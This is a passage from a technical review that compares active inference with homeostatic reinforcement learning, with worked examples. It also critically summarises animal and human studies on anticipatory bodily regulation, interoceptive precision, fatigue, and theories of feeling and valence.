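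Under this translation, a modeller who gives each need its own Gaussian also assumes that thirst has no effect on the value of food. That choice corresponds to n = 2 and m = 1, for which the thirsty agent in the table would value the snack at 15 instead of 3.4. To reproduce the competition between needs, the modeller has to use a joint distribution in which the penalty for a deviation in one variable depends on how far the others are from their set points.

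Weighting a nutrient more heavily in the drive corresponds to a more precise, or sharper, preference for it in active inference. In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues weighted the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as the red one, and the agents gradually changed from balancing both nutrients to regulating only blue.

### What does active inference add?

The risk of a policy, introduced earlier as the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, splits into two parts:

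risk = −E_Q[ln C(o)] − H[Q(o)]

With a Gaussian preference over an accurately sensed bodily variable, the first part is the expected drive, up to scale. The second part, the entropy of the predicted observations, lowers the risk of policies with more varied outcomes. Expected free energy then adds ambiguity, which cancels any variety that comes from an unreliable signal. What remains is the expected information gain:

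G = −E_Q[ln C(o)] − (H[Q(o)] − ambiguity)

So entropy, ambiguity and the value of information together form a single addition to the reward, a bonus for observations expected to inform the agent about hidden states.

The bonus can change which policy wins. Suppose one policy keeps the body steadily at 37°C and another lets it vary around 37.5°C, with equal ambiguity:

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected squared deviation | Risk, preference σ = 0.5°C | Risk, preference σ = 0.1°C |
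|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 37.0°C | 0.1°C | 0.01 | 1.13 nats | 0 nats |
| Warm and variable | 37.5°C | 0.5°C | 0.50 | 0.50 nats | 22.9 nats |

A reward learner with a squared drive chooses the steady policy. The active inference agent with the wider preference chooses the warm one, much as the glucose agent preferred foraging to a guaranteed dose of sugar. As in that case, narrowing the preference reverses the choice. The scale of C also helps determine what the active inference agent chooses, because doubling every log-preference halves the relative weight of the information bonus, whereas doubling every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent that only maximises reward.

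*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows when active inference and reward maximisation agree. If the preferences put all their probability on the outcomes with the most reward, active inference can maximise expected total reward. But the standard scheme guarantees this only when the agent plans one step ahead. Over longer horizons, optimal planning has to allow for what the agent will do in each situation it might reach, whereas the standard scheme scores fixed sequences of actions. A newer version, sophisticated inference, plans recursively and can be optimal over any finite number of steps. These proofs assume that the agent already knows how its world works.

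In the T-shaped maze from earlier, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, staying outside the arms for two steps has a total log weight of 1.39. The fixed plan "visit the cue, then go left" scores only 1.24, since it goes left whatever the cue shows. The information bonus of 0.69 raises it to 1.93, so the agent visits the cue. A recursive planner visits the cue without the bonus, because it takes into account that it will choose the arm after seeing the cue. It would then find the reward with probability 0.98, so this plan scores 0.69 + 1.08 = 1.77 on log weight alone. In this maze, the bonus makes up for the standard planner having to fix the arm in advance.

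Bonuses of this kind also appear outside active inference. Gottwald and Braun note that many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy term to encourage exploration. They also describe an older tradition in which an agent trades off expected energy against entropy, and the best compromise is a distribution proportional to e^(−βE). If the energy E is the drive and β is 1, this is Keramati and Gutkin's distribution over bodily states. However, the learning algorithms usually reward variety in the agent's actions, while active inference rewards variety in what the agent will observe.

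Free energy measures how well a model explains observations the agent already has, so using it for planning means extending it to observations the agent hasn't yet made. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that expected free energy isn't simply the ordinary quantity carried forward in time. The extension they consider most natural discourages exploration, and subtracting the information gain from it gives expected free energy. An agent's curiosity therefore isn't a consequence of minimising free energy. The information-gain bonus may still be a good idea, but a modeller who includes it to make an agent curious is making a further choice.

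Homeostatic agents can learn to explore without the bonus. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), an agent chooses between resting and three feeding sites. One site provides food 90% of the time, and the food has a 1% chance of moving at each step. The agent loses 0.05 units of energy per step and gains 0.12 from each meal, so if it chose sites at random, it would gain only 0.036 per step on average and eventually starve. An agent that observed only its current energy survived for long only when the food happened to stay put. Another agent, which had a network with memory and also observed its last action, learned to search when the food moved. It survived much longer, especially if it could see its last four energy readings.

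That agent needed extensive training, during which it could die and start again. An agent with an information bonus and a suitable model could search on its first attempt. This is a considerable advantage for an agent with a real body, provided its model is good enough to predict which actions are informative and which are fatal.

### A target set by the body's capacity

Neither a drive nor a preference explains where the set point comes from. Sennesh and colleagues address this question with control theory, which engineers use to steer physical systems along a desired course. They treat the brain as a controller that steers the body along a *reference trajectory*, a target that changes with what the person is doing. A dodgeball player, for example, needs higher blood pressure while playing than on the bench.

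They distinguish resources, such as blood glucose, from the processes that change them, such as sweating and shivering. A resource can often drift within a range without triggering a response. The processes have limits. For instance, the reflex that steadies blood pressure responds strongly to changes near the middle of its S-shaped curve and hardly at all near the ends. A body close to either end has little capacity left to deal with another disturbance.

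Sennesh and colleagues use this to define a *reference distribution*, in which the probability of a state corresponds to how well the body could handle a disturbance from that state. If, for illustration, the probability were proportional to the slope of a standard logistic curve, a state at the centre would be about 2.4 times as probable as one two units away, and about 14 times as probable as one four units away. In this scheme, the brain can sense through interoception how efficiently the body is working, and it doesn't need a separate reward system to evaluate its plans.

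This distribution looks much like a prior preference, but it comes from physiology. In principle, an experimenter could measure the response curve and derive the distribution before observing any choices. The approach also distinguishes *prediction error*, the difference between a measurement and what the controller predicted, from *control error*, the difference between the body's state and the target. A feverish person who knows that his temperature is 39°C has almost no prediction error but a large control error.

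### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that acts to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, silent room until it starved, because nothing unexpected would happen to it before then. Philosophers call this the dark room problem.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model assigns a high probability to being fed will find the dark room increasingly surprising as it gets hungrier. This reply relies on bodily preferences, which do get the agent out of the room. Suppose the agent loses one unit of energy a step and has a Gaussian preference for its set point, with a standard deviation of two units. The unpredictable sights outside add 3 nats of surprise a step, and reaching food takes two steps. By the seventh step without food, hunger alone adds 6.1 nats of surprise a step,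 more than the 6 nats the sights would add over the whole trip. The agent rests while it is full and leaves when it is hungry, much as many animals do.

The reply works only because evidence does not change the preference. An agent that understands its own metabolism can predict that it will get hungry in the room, so hunger is surprising only relative to the preferred distribution, which the modeller has fixed. The glucose agent that learned its preferences by counting would have come to prefer starvation, because its preferences changed with what it observed.

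Bodily preferences give an agent no reason to leave the room if it contains a food dispenser. A homeostatic learner that is at its set point and has a reliable supply of food also gains nothing by leaving. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin suggest combining homeostatic reward with rewards for novelty to improve exploration. Expected free energy gives the well-fed agent a reason to look outside as long as it has something to learn there, but that reason depends on the information bonus, which, on Millidge and colleagues' analysis, has to be added to the objective.

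Another reply, from an article on Robohub, is that nature provides plenty of novelty, so an agent that only wants to preserve order may still have to learn useful skills. That explains why an animal would build a shelter, but not why it would leave a dark room that already shelters it well.

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Colin Klein (2018) argues that predictive coding solutions to the dark room problem either don't fit the evidence or require an impractical amount of computation. Klein accepts that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model. The dark room is a weak objection to the simulated agents in this literature, because they have fixed preferences and leave the room when they need to. It is a strong objection to the claim that avoiding surprise alone explains motivation, since the agent's needs and curiosity both have to come from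 somewhere else.

### Beliefs and desires

A feverish patient can expect his temperature to be 39°C tonight and want it to be 37°C. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire motivates someone to change the world to match the desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that theories that treat everything as prediction leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

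The language of active inference invites this objection, as when Pezzulo and colleagues treat an animal's expectations as a record of evolutionary value. How often a species occupies a state is a fact that someone could believe, but it isn't the same as how much an animal wants to be in it. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young. Such a parent seeks a state that its healthy relatives rarely occupy.

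In a planning model, new evidence changes the patient's forecast, Q, but not his preference, C. The usual defence is that the two are therefore mathematically distinct, which is true but supports the philosophical objection. If C never responds to evidence and exists to guide action, it functions as a desire, and calling it a belief adds only that it has the form of a probability distribution.

Reflex models are more vulnerable because they use the same distribution as both prediction and target. Unless that distribution is clamped, the set point can drift towards the body's current state, which is a problem with treating a need as an ordinary belief. Clamping bodily preferences makes sense, since an animal whose preferred oxygen level fell to match a shortage wouldn't survive. But that reason is practical, and it doesn't make the clamped distribution any more like a belief.

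A reward isn't quite a desire either. The simplest learning agents store only how well each action has tended to turn out, so their behaviour, like the habits described earlier, adjusts slowly when an outcome loses its value. A planner that uses C adjusts at once, so in this respect a prior preference resembles a desire more than a stored value does. But this advantage comes from planning with a model, which reinforcement learning agents can also do. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their agent that predicts each action's outcome and calculates the reduction in drive from that prediction.

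Many desires have no obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin name rewards from novelty and social life as a challenge for their theory. A modeller can still write a preference for winning at chess into C, but bodily regulation doesn't explain why that preference is there or why evidence shouldn't change it.

### Choosing the preferences afterwards

Critics also argue that active inference can fit any behaviour. It can explain an animal that seeks warmth by saying that it prefers warmth, and one that walks into a fire by saying that it prefers the fire. The agents that learned to prefer a hole in a frozen lake show that the mathematics rules out few preferences.

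Homeostatic reinforcement learning faces the same charge. When Keramati and Gutkin submitted their paper, the reviewers, whose comments eLife published, pointed out that overeating and drug use plainly don't serve homeostasis. The paper handles very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward. With a squared drive and a food that supplies K units, this is equivalent to raising the set point by

T / 2K

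If T is 6 and K is 3, the agent eats as if its set point were one unit higher, or as if it underestimated its energy by one unit. We can't tell from its choices about this food whether it enjoys the taste, needs more energy or misreads its body. A second food with the same T but a K of 6 can help, because enjoying the taste should then appear to raise the set point by only half a unit, whereas a real change in the set point wouldn't depend on the food.

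The four-legged agents raise the same difficulty. They ignored the red nutrient if their bodies discarded it, and nearly ignored it if the drive gave it little weight. An observer with only a record of what an agent ate might conclude that it didn't care about red food, when in fact its body had no use for it.

Defenders often answer that the free energy principle is a mathematical framework, and that only specific models make testable claims. This is reasonable, but it means that a model's success supports its preferences and other assumptions more than it supports the principle. Bodily preferences make the answer stronger because researchers can measure them without watching the animal choose. For example, a physiologist can find the temperature at which proteins coagulate, or the range over which a reflex responds. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite an argument that the drive function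 has properties compatible with the way an animal's chance of survival changes with its internal state. Such measurements constrain where the preferred range lies better than how wide it is, and earlier examples showed that the width can decide what an agent does. They provide very little evidence about preferences for company, or for being predictable to Bob.

Even a stable bodily variable may not reflect a preference. Keramati and Gutkin argue that if a variable settles at some level because opposing processes balance, one can always write an energy function with its minimum there and treat that level as a set point. One could do the same for a bath. If the tap raises the water by 2 centimetres a minute and the drain removes a tenth of the depth each minute, the water settles at 20 centimetres, and one could say that the bath has a drive to stay at that depth. But if somebody opens the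 tap to 3 centimetres a minute, the water settles at 30, and explaining that by a preference requires a new one. A preference explains behaviour only if the same preference still predicts what the agent will do when its surroundings change.

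## Do animals and people regulate themselves this way?

A modeller can look up a simulated agent's preferences in its code, but researchers have to infer a living animal's preferences from its hormones, nerve cells and behaviour. Animals clearly prepare for some bodily needs before those needs arise. It is much harder to show that they do this using the calculations active inference describes, because other mechanisms would produce most of the same measurements.

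### Hormones that rise before a meal

In *Conditioned insulin secretion and meal feeding in rats*, Woods, Vasselli and colleagues (1977) fed rats at a fixed time each day. The rats' insulin rose at the usual mealtime, before they had eaten. An odour that regularly accompanied food came to have the same effect.

Error correction can't easily explain this early release of insulin. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and a rat that hasn't eaten for most of a day has no excess glucose to remove. A controller that responded only to the present level would hold insulin back. The early release makes sense only as preparation for glucose that is about to arrive.

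Ghrelin, a stomach hormone that promotes eating, also follows a learned schedule. In *Effects of a fixed meal pattern on ghrelin secretion*, Drazen, Vahl and colleagues (2006) gave rats food for four hours a day, and ghrelin peaked shortly before the food was due. By then the rats had gone about 20 hours without eating, so a growing deficit might explain some of the rise. The insulin result is clearer evidence of anticipation because insulin lowers glucose below its normal level before the meal brings it back.

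### Neurons that respond before the blood does

Chen, Lin and colleagues (*Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, 2015) used an optical fibre to record from AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus of mice. These neurons are active when an animal is short of energy, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. When the experimenters showed food to a fasted mouse, the neurons' activity dropped within seconds, before the mouse took a bite. The mouse still went on to eat, so the momentary activity of these neurons can't be a simple measure of how much it wants food.

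The drop in AgRP neuron activity lasts only if calories follow. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (Su, Alhadeff and Betley, 2017) reports that a calorie-free gel reduced the neurons' activity briefly, whereas nutrients in the gut kept it low. The early response therefore behaves like a forecast that later signals from the gut can confirm or overturn.

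Thirst works similarly. Neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure exposed to the blood, become active when the blood is too concentrated. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues recorded from these neurons in thirsty mice in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (2016). Activity fell soon after the mice began to drink, well before the water could have diluted their blood. Eating raised it just as early, before the food had concentrated the blood. Cooling the mouth without water also reduced activity, so the neurons seem to use coolness as a proxy for water, as an animal uses a sweet taste to predict glucose.

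In *Estimation of current and future physiological states in insular cortex*, Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020) imaged neurons in the insular cortex, the part of the cortex that receives signals from the organs, in hungry or thirsty mice as they ate or drank their fill. The background pattern of activity changed gradually as the body recovered. But when a hungry mouse saw a cue for food, the pattern briefly shifted towards the one that the same neurons would show after the mouse was full. The researchers interpret this as a prediction of the body's future state.

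This is the most specific of these results, because the active inference planner needs both an estimate of the present state and a prediction of the next one. But it doesn't distinguish active inference from other models. Keramati and Gutkin's reward learner, which estimates what a meal will do to its body, could use the same two quantities. An engineer could also build a feedforward controller that predicts satiety from a cue without representing preferences as probabilities.

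Devaluation could narrow the possibilities. If a mouse learned, away from the usual cue, that the food no longer contained calories, an insular response based on a model should change the next time the cue appeared, while one based on a stored association should not. An immediate change would still fit both active inference and a reward learner that plans with a model. To separate those, an experimenter would need to offer a choice for which the two predict different behavior, such as one between a reliable meal and a slightly worse one that teaches the animal something useful. The experimenter would then have to rule out an ordinary exploration bonus as the explanation.

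### Tapping along with a heartbeat

Research on people has concentrated on the precision of bodily signals. In *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020) asked whether people with psychiatric disorders give these signals too little weight. They analysed data from 434 people, 52 of them healthy, who pressed a key whenever they felt their heart beat.

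Each participant did this for one minute under three conditions. In the first, they could guess. In the second, they were told to press only when they felt a beat. In the third, they had the same instruction but also took a deep breath and held it for as long as they could, which was meant to make the heartbeat easier to feel. As a control, they also tapped to a series of tones.

The model divides the time between two heartbeats in half. A person who responds to a beat should tap in the half just after it and not in the half just before the next one. Two numbers describe the tapping: h, the prior probability of a heartbeat, and r, the reliability of the bodily signal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a tap in each half:

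P(tap | just after a beat) = hr / [hr + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

P(tap | just before a beat) = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r]

With r at 0.5, the signal carries no information and the two probabilities are equal. A value below 0.5 means that the person tends to tap just ahead of each beat, which also requires some knowledge of the heart's rhythm. The researchers therefore measured precision as the distance of r from 0.5, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The group averages were:

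| Group | Participants | Guessing | No guessing | Breath-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 52 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Anxiety | 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Depression | 69 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Depression and anxiety | 153 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Eating disorder | 14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Substance use disorder | 131 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Precision rose during the breath-hold only in the healthy group, and was higher there than in any patient group. A Bayesian comparison favoured a single difference between healthy people and patients over separate effects for each diagnosis, by a factor of about 800. The prior h fell, as it should, when participants were told not to guess, but there was evidence against an overall difference in h between healthy people and patients.

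The effect on behaviour is small. If h is 0.18 and precision is 0.07, taps occur in about 23% of the intervals just after a beat and 14% of those just before one. With a precision of 0.04, the figures are 20% and 16%.

A precision of 0.04 is also about what random tapping would produce. Because the measure ignores the direction of the difference, chance always pushes it above zero. By a rough calculation, someone who taps at random 25 times during 70 heartbeats scores 0.04 on average. So the patients' averages during the breath-hold, and everyone's at rest, are hard to distinguish from no perception. This would explain why a person's precision in one condition was a poor predictor of their precision in another. But chance affects healthy people and patients alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

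### A model with as many numbers as the data

The success of this model is weak evidence that the brain performs Bayesian inference. Taking the logarithm of the odds of a tap turns the two equations into

log-odds just after a beat = ln[h/(1 − h)] + ln[r/(1 − r)]

log-odds just before a beat = ln[h/(1 − h)] − ln[r/(1 − r)]

Any two tapping rates between 0 and 1 correspond to some pair of values for h and r. The model converts the rates into an overall readiness to tap and a sensitivity to the heartbeat, which a psychologist could also calculate without assuming anything about Bayes' rule. It correctly classified 85% of the intervals in the no-guessing condition, but participants tapped in only about 18% of them, so always predicting no tap would have been right about 82% of the time.

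Separating the two numbers is still useful. The traditional score for this task compares only the number of beats reported with the number that occurred, so someone who felt nothing but tapped 60 times during 70 heartbeats would score 86%. Smith and colleagues found that when guessing was against the rules, this score mostly reflected the prior, which is a problem for studies that use it to measure precision. For example, *Interoceptive accuracy moderates the response to a glucose load*, by Young, Gaylor and colleagues, treats accuracy on interoceptive tests as a possible indicator of how precisely a person senses the body. If the test involves counting heartbeats, a high score may show only that the person is willing to report them.

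Even the new measure mixes perception with timing. Everyone could hear the tones, yet average precision for them was only 0.12 to 0.21. The researchers adjusted for tone precision, heart rate, medication and the time the pulse takes to reach the ear, but not for how long each person held their breath. A participant who stopped early would have had the stronger heartbeat signal for less of the minute. However, patients with depression or substance use disorders rated their heartbeats during the breath-hold as about as intense as healthy participants did, which counts against the idea that their signal was weaker.

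The task also doesn't show whether patients regulate their hearts any worse. Imprecise sensing weakens the corrective action in only some of the models described earlier, and a finding about perception doesn't establish which kind describes how people regulate their hearts.

### Did the result replicate?

Smith's group had set aside the second half of the same project to check the result. Lavalley, Hakimi and colleagues (2023), in *Transdiagnostic failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, preregistered their analysis and tested 59 healthy people and 226 patients. Precision during the breath-hold was 0.058 in the healthy group and 0.040 in the patients (p = 0.011), and again only the healthy group had higher precision than at rest. Priors again did not differ between the groups.

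The replication is weaker than this makes it sound. The crucial test was whether the breath-hold changed precision differently in the two groups. Its p-value was 0.086 in the simple analysis and 0.045 after the planned adjustments for age, heart rate and other factors. The researchers also had to exclude 172 people, more than a third of those with usable recordings, because video showed them taking their own pulse. Exclusions of all kinds removed similar shares of the healthy participants (37%) and the patients (41%), but with so many people missing, the sample may not represent either group well. A person's precision in one condition also didn't correlate significantly with their precision in another, which makes it a doubtful basis for diagnosing individuals.

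Lavalley and colleagues also found the increase in a separate sample of healthy people. A further analysis, *Perceptual insensitivity to the modulation of interoceptive signals* (Smith, Feinstein and colleagues, 2021), found that healthy people improved across the three conditions while patients barely did. It comes from the same institute as the 2020 study and its groups are almost the same size, so it probably covers many of the same people. Support for a difference between patients and healthy people during a breath-hold is moderate and comes entirely from one research group. Other laboratories would need to replicate it, preferably with a way to stop participants from taking their pulse.

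Brain recordings provide a different test. The brain produces a small electrical response to each heartbeat, and researchers have proposed that the size of this response reflects the precision of the signal. Banellis and Cruse (2021), in *Heartbeat-evoked potentials during interoceptive-exteroceptive integration are not consistent with precision-weighting*, report that these responses don't fit this proposal when people combine heartbeats with signals from outside the body. The concept of precision therefore has some support from tapping but less from the electrical activity that should accompany it.

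### Fatigue as a verdict on one's own regulation

Persistent failure to regulate the body might itself affect how a person feels and behaves. Stephan and colleagues propose that the brain monitors how well it regulates the body. They call the resulting belief *allostatic self-efficacy*, after the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for people's confidence that they can do what a situation requires.

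On their account, a healthy reflex lowers interoceptive surprise. If surprise stays high or rises despite the brain's efforts, the brain concludes that its actions aren't working, and the person feels fatigue. Ordinary tiredness after exercise is different because rest lets the muscles recover, which lowers surprise. A person with a chronic inflammatory disease can rest for a week without lowering it.

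Fatigue may be useful at first, since someone with no effective action available saves energy by doing less. In the theory, depression can follow if the bodily error persists, because the belief that one can't control one's body may spread to work, relationships and everything else, much as animals exposed to inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. Stephan and colleagues don't claim that all depression arises this way, and they acknowledge that depression can also precede fatigue.

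The theory explains why fatigue accompanies so many unrelated diseases. It applies whichever variable is off target, and in either direction, so it also covers an overactive thyroid, which makes more energy available. It even allows for fatigue in a body that is working normally. In multiple sclerosis, for example, a lesion in the sensory part of the insula could produce error signals that no action can remove, because the fault is in the sensor.

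This breadth makes the theory hard to test. Fatigue could begin in the sensors, the brain's forecasts, the reflexes, the body itself or the belief about control, so almost any abnormality in a fatigued patient is compatible with it. In some of the early experiments that Stephan and colleagues cite, healthy volunteers received a typhoid vaccine, which causes mild inflammation. How fatigued they felt correlated with changes in activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The theory would predict that, but so would the older view that inflammation causes fatigue by altering brain chemistry, without any judgement about control.

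The belief about control distinguishes the theory, and later studies have tried to measure it. *Interoceptive and metacognitive facets of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* examined 71 people with multiple sclerosis, using questions about how they relate to bodily sensations and a test of how well they judge their own perception of the outside world. Hess, von Werder and colleagues (2024) write in *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference* that earlier work had linked a lower sense of bodily control to greater fatigue.

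Hess and colleagues turned the theory into a diagram of causes and tested it on questionnaires from 60 healthy people. No questionnaire measures allostatic self-efficacy directly, so they added up two scales, one for not worrying about bodily discomfort and one for trusting the body. The results were mixed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeling in control of the body reduces fatigue | Supported by all three methods of estimation |
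| Feeling in control of the body is unrelated to general self-efficacy, given age and gender | Contradicted |
| Fatigue and low general self-efficacy together produce depression | No evidence |

The contradicted prediction is easy to fix. A person's general confidence probably depends partly on confidence in the body, and Hess and colleagues added that link to their diagram. The missing effect on depression matters more, because the theory uses that effect to explain how one condition leads to the other. But the volunteers had few symptoms of depression, so they were a poor sample for detecting it.

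The data behind the supported prediction don't show which way the effect runs. Hess and colleagues describe their result as suggesting that a sense of control affects fatigue, but that direction comes from the diagram they assumed. If the arrow is reversed, so that fatigue erodes trust in the body, the diagram implies exactly the same pattern of statistical independence. Poor sleep, which the study didn't measure, could also contribute to both fatigue and low trust in the body.

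An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the belief without changing the body. Researchers might give two groups of patients the same treatment and show only one group convincing evidence that it is working. If the belief matters, that group should feel less fatigued even when blood tests find no difference between the groups. The theory also predicts that surprise about the body will change before fatigue does. Testing this requires a measure of interoceptive surprise, and a questionnaire about trusting one's body is a poor substitute.

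### Telling a moved set point from a tighter one

Heartbeat tapping estimates the precision of a bodily signal. The reflex model of Stephan and colleagues includes a second precision, which describes how tightly the body holds a variable to its set point. In *Inference on Homeostatic Belief Precision*, Unal, Eren and colleagues (2021) developed two ways to estimate this second precision from measurements of the body, of the regulatory signals acting on it, or of both. They have applied these methods to simulated data, so the methods are tools for future experiments and do not yet provide evidence about people.

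The regulatory signals are useful because the speed of recovery in the reflex model depends only on π/λ, the precision divided by the time constant. If a deviation shrinks from 1.5 to 0.55 in ten minutes, π could be 1 with a λ of ten minutes, or 4 with a λ of 40 minutes. Researchers can't distinguish a strong command to a slow organ from a weak command to a fast one by measuring only the variable, but they could by recording the nerve activity or hormone that carries the command.

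A single measurement of the command isn't enough either. In the reflex model, the corrective action at a bodily state x is −π(x − μ), where μ is the set point. Suppose the set point and the precision both start at 1, and then one of them increases:

| Regulator | Action at x = −0.5 | Action at x = 1.5 | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Set point raised to 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
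| Precision raised to 1.67 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 1 |

At −0.5, raising the set point and raising the precision strengthen the response by the same amount. At 1.5, they have opposite effects, because the regulator with the higher set point still pushes the variable up while the more precise one pushes it down harder than before. To tell the changes apart, an experimenter has to disturb the variable in both directions and plot the response against the deviation. The line crosses zero at the set point, and its slope is the precision.

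Measuring the body before any disturbance also helps, because only a change of set point shifts the variable's average level in advance. The model of Stephan and colleagues therefore predicts that if volunteers know heat is coming, their temperature should fall slightly beforehand. If they know only that either heat or cold is coming, their resting temperature should stay the same, but their response to a deviation in either direction should become steeper. A reflex that only links a warning to early cooling would not produce the second result, although a well-designed engineering controller with an adjustable gain could.

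Preferences for food or water need a different test, because an animal pursues them by choosing actions rather than by reflex. As with Grimbly and colleagues' simulated foragers, an experimenter can't tell from survival alone whether a thirsty animal senses its thirst more precisely or wants water more. The two have to be measured separately, for instance by testing how small a change in hydration the animal can detect and how hard it will work for a drink. The same goes for social buffering, where a companion might change either the bodily response to a threat or the animal's tolerance of it.

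The mouse experiments by Livneh and colleagues come close to such a separation. When they stimulated hunger neurons in well-fed mice, the animals responded to food cues as if they were hungry, but background activity in the insular cortex kept the pattern of a full stomach. This part of the brain showed no sign of a changed estimate of the body, so the effect looks more like a stronger preference than a sharper or different perception. However, the stimulated neurons are normally active during an energy deficit, so other brain areas may have used their activity as evidence that the body needed food. Recording from those areas as well would show whether the animal's estimate of its hunger had stayed the same.

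## Does regulating a body give an agent feelings?

Recordings from a mouse's brain can show how the mouse estimates its needs and how strongly it acts on them, but not whether it feels hungry. Several researchers think bodily regulation explains feelings as well. Hunger, thirst and breathlessness each concern a variable that an animal has to keep within limits. They usually get worse as the variable moves off target and ease as it recovers. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* goes further and proposes that consciousness began with such feelings, which inform an organism that it exists and how well it is faring.

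*Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood* describes where a feeling would enter active inference. When blood sugar falls too low, prediction errors from the body change the brain's expectations, and this change leads to an experience of hunger. Simulated agents go through the same kind of steps between low glucose and eating, but nothing in their equations refers to an experience. An argument that an agent has feelings because it regulates a body therefore needs a further premise.

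### The experience of being a body

Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, argue that the experience of being a body comes from predictions that help control it. They start from the idea that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals. They add that predictions about the inside of the body serve mainly to regulate it, a process they call *instrumental interoceptive inference*. The argument also needs the premise that the purpose of a prediction shapes the experience that goes with it.

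They use these premises to explain why being a body doesn't feel like perceiving an object, and why it feels stable over time. Predicting how a cup would look from the other side helps a brain recognise it. To keep blood pressure steady, a brain has to predict how the pressure will respond to a faster heartbeat, but it doesn't need to predict what the arteries look like. This could be why a cup seems to have a far side but a feeling of vitality doesn't. Successful regulation also keeps the predicted values nearly constant, so the sense of being a body would change little from hour to hour.

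Seth and Tsakiris describe perception of the outside world as a generalisation of the imperative to stay alive in their paper's highlights, which Bownds (2018) reproduces in *Being a Beast Machine*. The title refers to René Descartes, who regarded animals as machines without minds. Seth and Tsakiris reply that people experience themselves as bodies because they are beast machines, not in spite of it.

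The argument explains what bodily experience is like better than it explains why there is any. A heating system that uses a weather forecast also makes predictions to control something, and few people think it experiences itself as a body. The purpose of a brain's predictions can explain what experience is like if we already accept that the predictions come with experience, but it doesn't show that they do.

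### Feeling as a measure of need

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) tries to explain why any physical process feels like something, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "hard problem". According to the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, Solms agrees with Chalmers that the functions of vision or memory don't explain experience, but thinks the function of feeling does. In his account, feeling registers whether things are going well or badly for an animal's survival, which lets the animal regulate itself in situations it hasn't predicted.

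For example, a person hardly notices breathing while reflexes regulate it, but in a smoke-filled room the need for air becomes impossible to ignore, and the person has to find a way out, which reflexes can't do. On Solms's account, a rise in expected uncertainty feels unpleasant and a fall feels pleasant.

"Uncertainty" has to include departures from what the body needs. Otherwise a person certain of suffocating would have nothing to feel bad about. Active inference allows this reading because suffocation is highly surprising relative to an animal's preferences, even when the animal can predict it.

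Solms places the mechanism for feeling in the upper brainstem. His evidence includes children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cerebral cortex but are awake for part of the day and show emotion. This suggests that emotional behaviour doesn't need the cortex. Concluding the same about feeling requires assuming that the children's smiles and cries are signs of feeling. That is a reasonable assumption about a child, but a sceptic could say that the brainstem produces the behaviour without any experience.

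The last premise is philosophical. Solms holds that experience and brain physiology are two appearances of one underlying process, as lightning and thunder are of an electrical discharge. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask how the physiology produces the experience. But physicists can describe in detail the discharge that causes both lightning and thunder. Solms proposes free energy minimisation as the common cause of experience and physiology, and it also describes processes that nobody thinks are conscious. The comparison therefore doesn't show why free energy minimisation should feel like something in this case.

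### Giving feelings a sign

*Valence* is the positive or negative character of an emotion. Surprise and free energy measure how large a mismatch is, so a model needs something else to distinguish good from bad. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, use the direction of change:

valence = −dF/dt

In one model, valence is positive while free energy falls and negative while it rises. The model also uses the second derivative of free energy, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, to distinguish emotions such as hope, fear, disappointment and relief. Negative valence serves to make the agent learn faster when its expectations are failing. In Khan and Lowe's stressed agent, by contrast, cortisol slowed learning.

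With the narrower of the earlier bell curves for body temperature, the penalty falls from 8 nats at 39°C to 2 nats at 38°C. A patient whose fever drops from 39°C to 38°C in an hour therefore has a valence of +6 nats per hour, even though he is still ill. This is the same as the reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning, up to scale. A patient whose temperature stays at 39°C has a valence of zero, the same as a healthy person. That seems wrong for a steady fever, and even more wrong for constant pain.

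Free energy also falls when an agent corrects a belief. In the earlier thermometer example, accepting the high reading lowered free energy by about 7.6, and cooling the body lowered it by another 1.6. Taken literally, the definition makes discovering a fever almost five times as pleasant as recovering from it. A modeller can avoid this by counting only the free energy that remains after the agent updates its beliefs.

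Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, tie valence to an agent's confidence in its own policies instead. The agent has one set of policy probabilities before an observation, based on expected free energy G, and another set after it. The difference gives a signal they call *affective charge*:

affective charge = (average G before) − (average G after)

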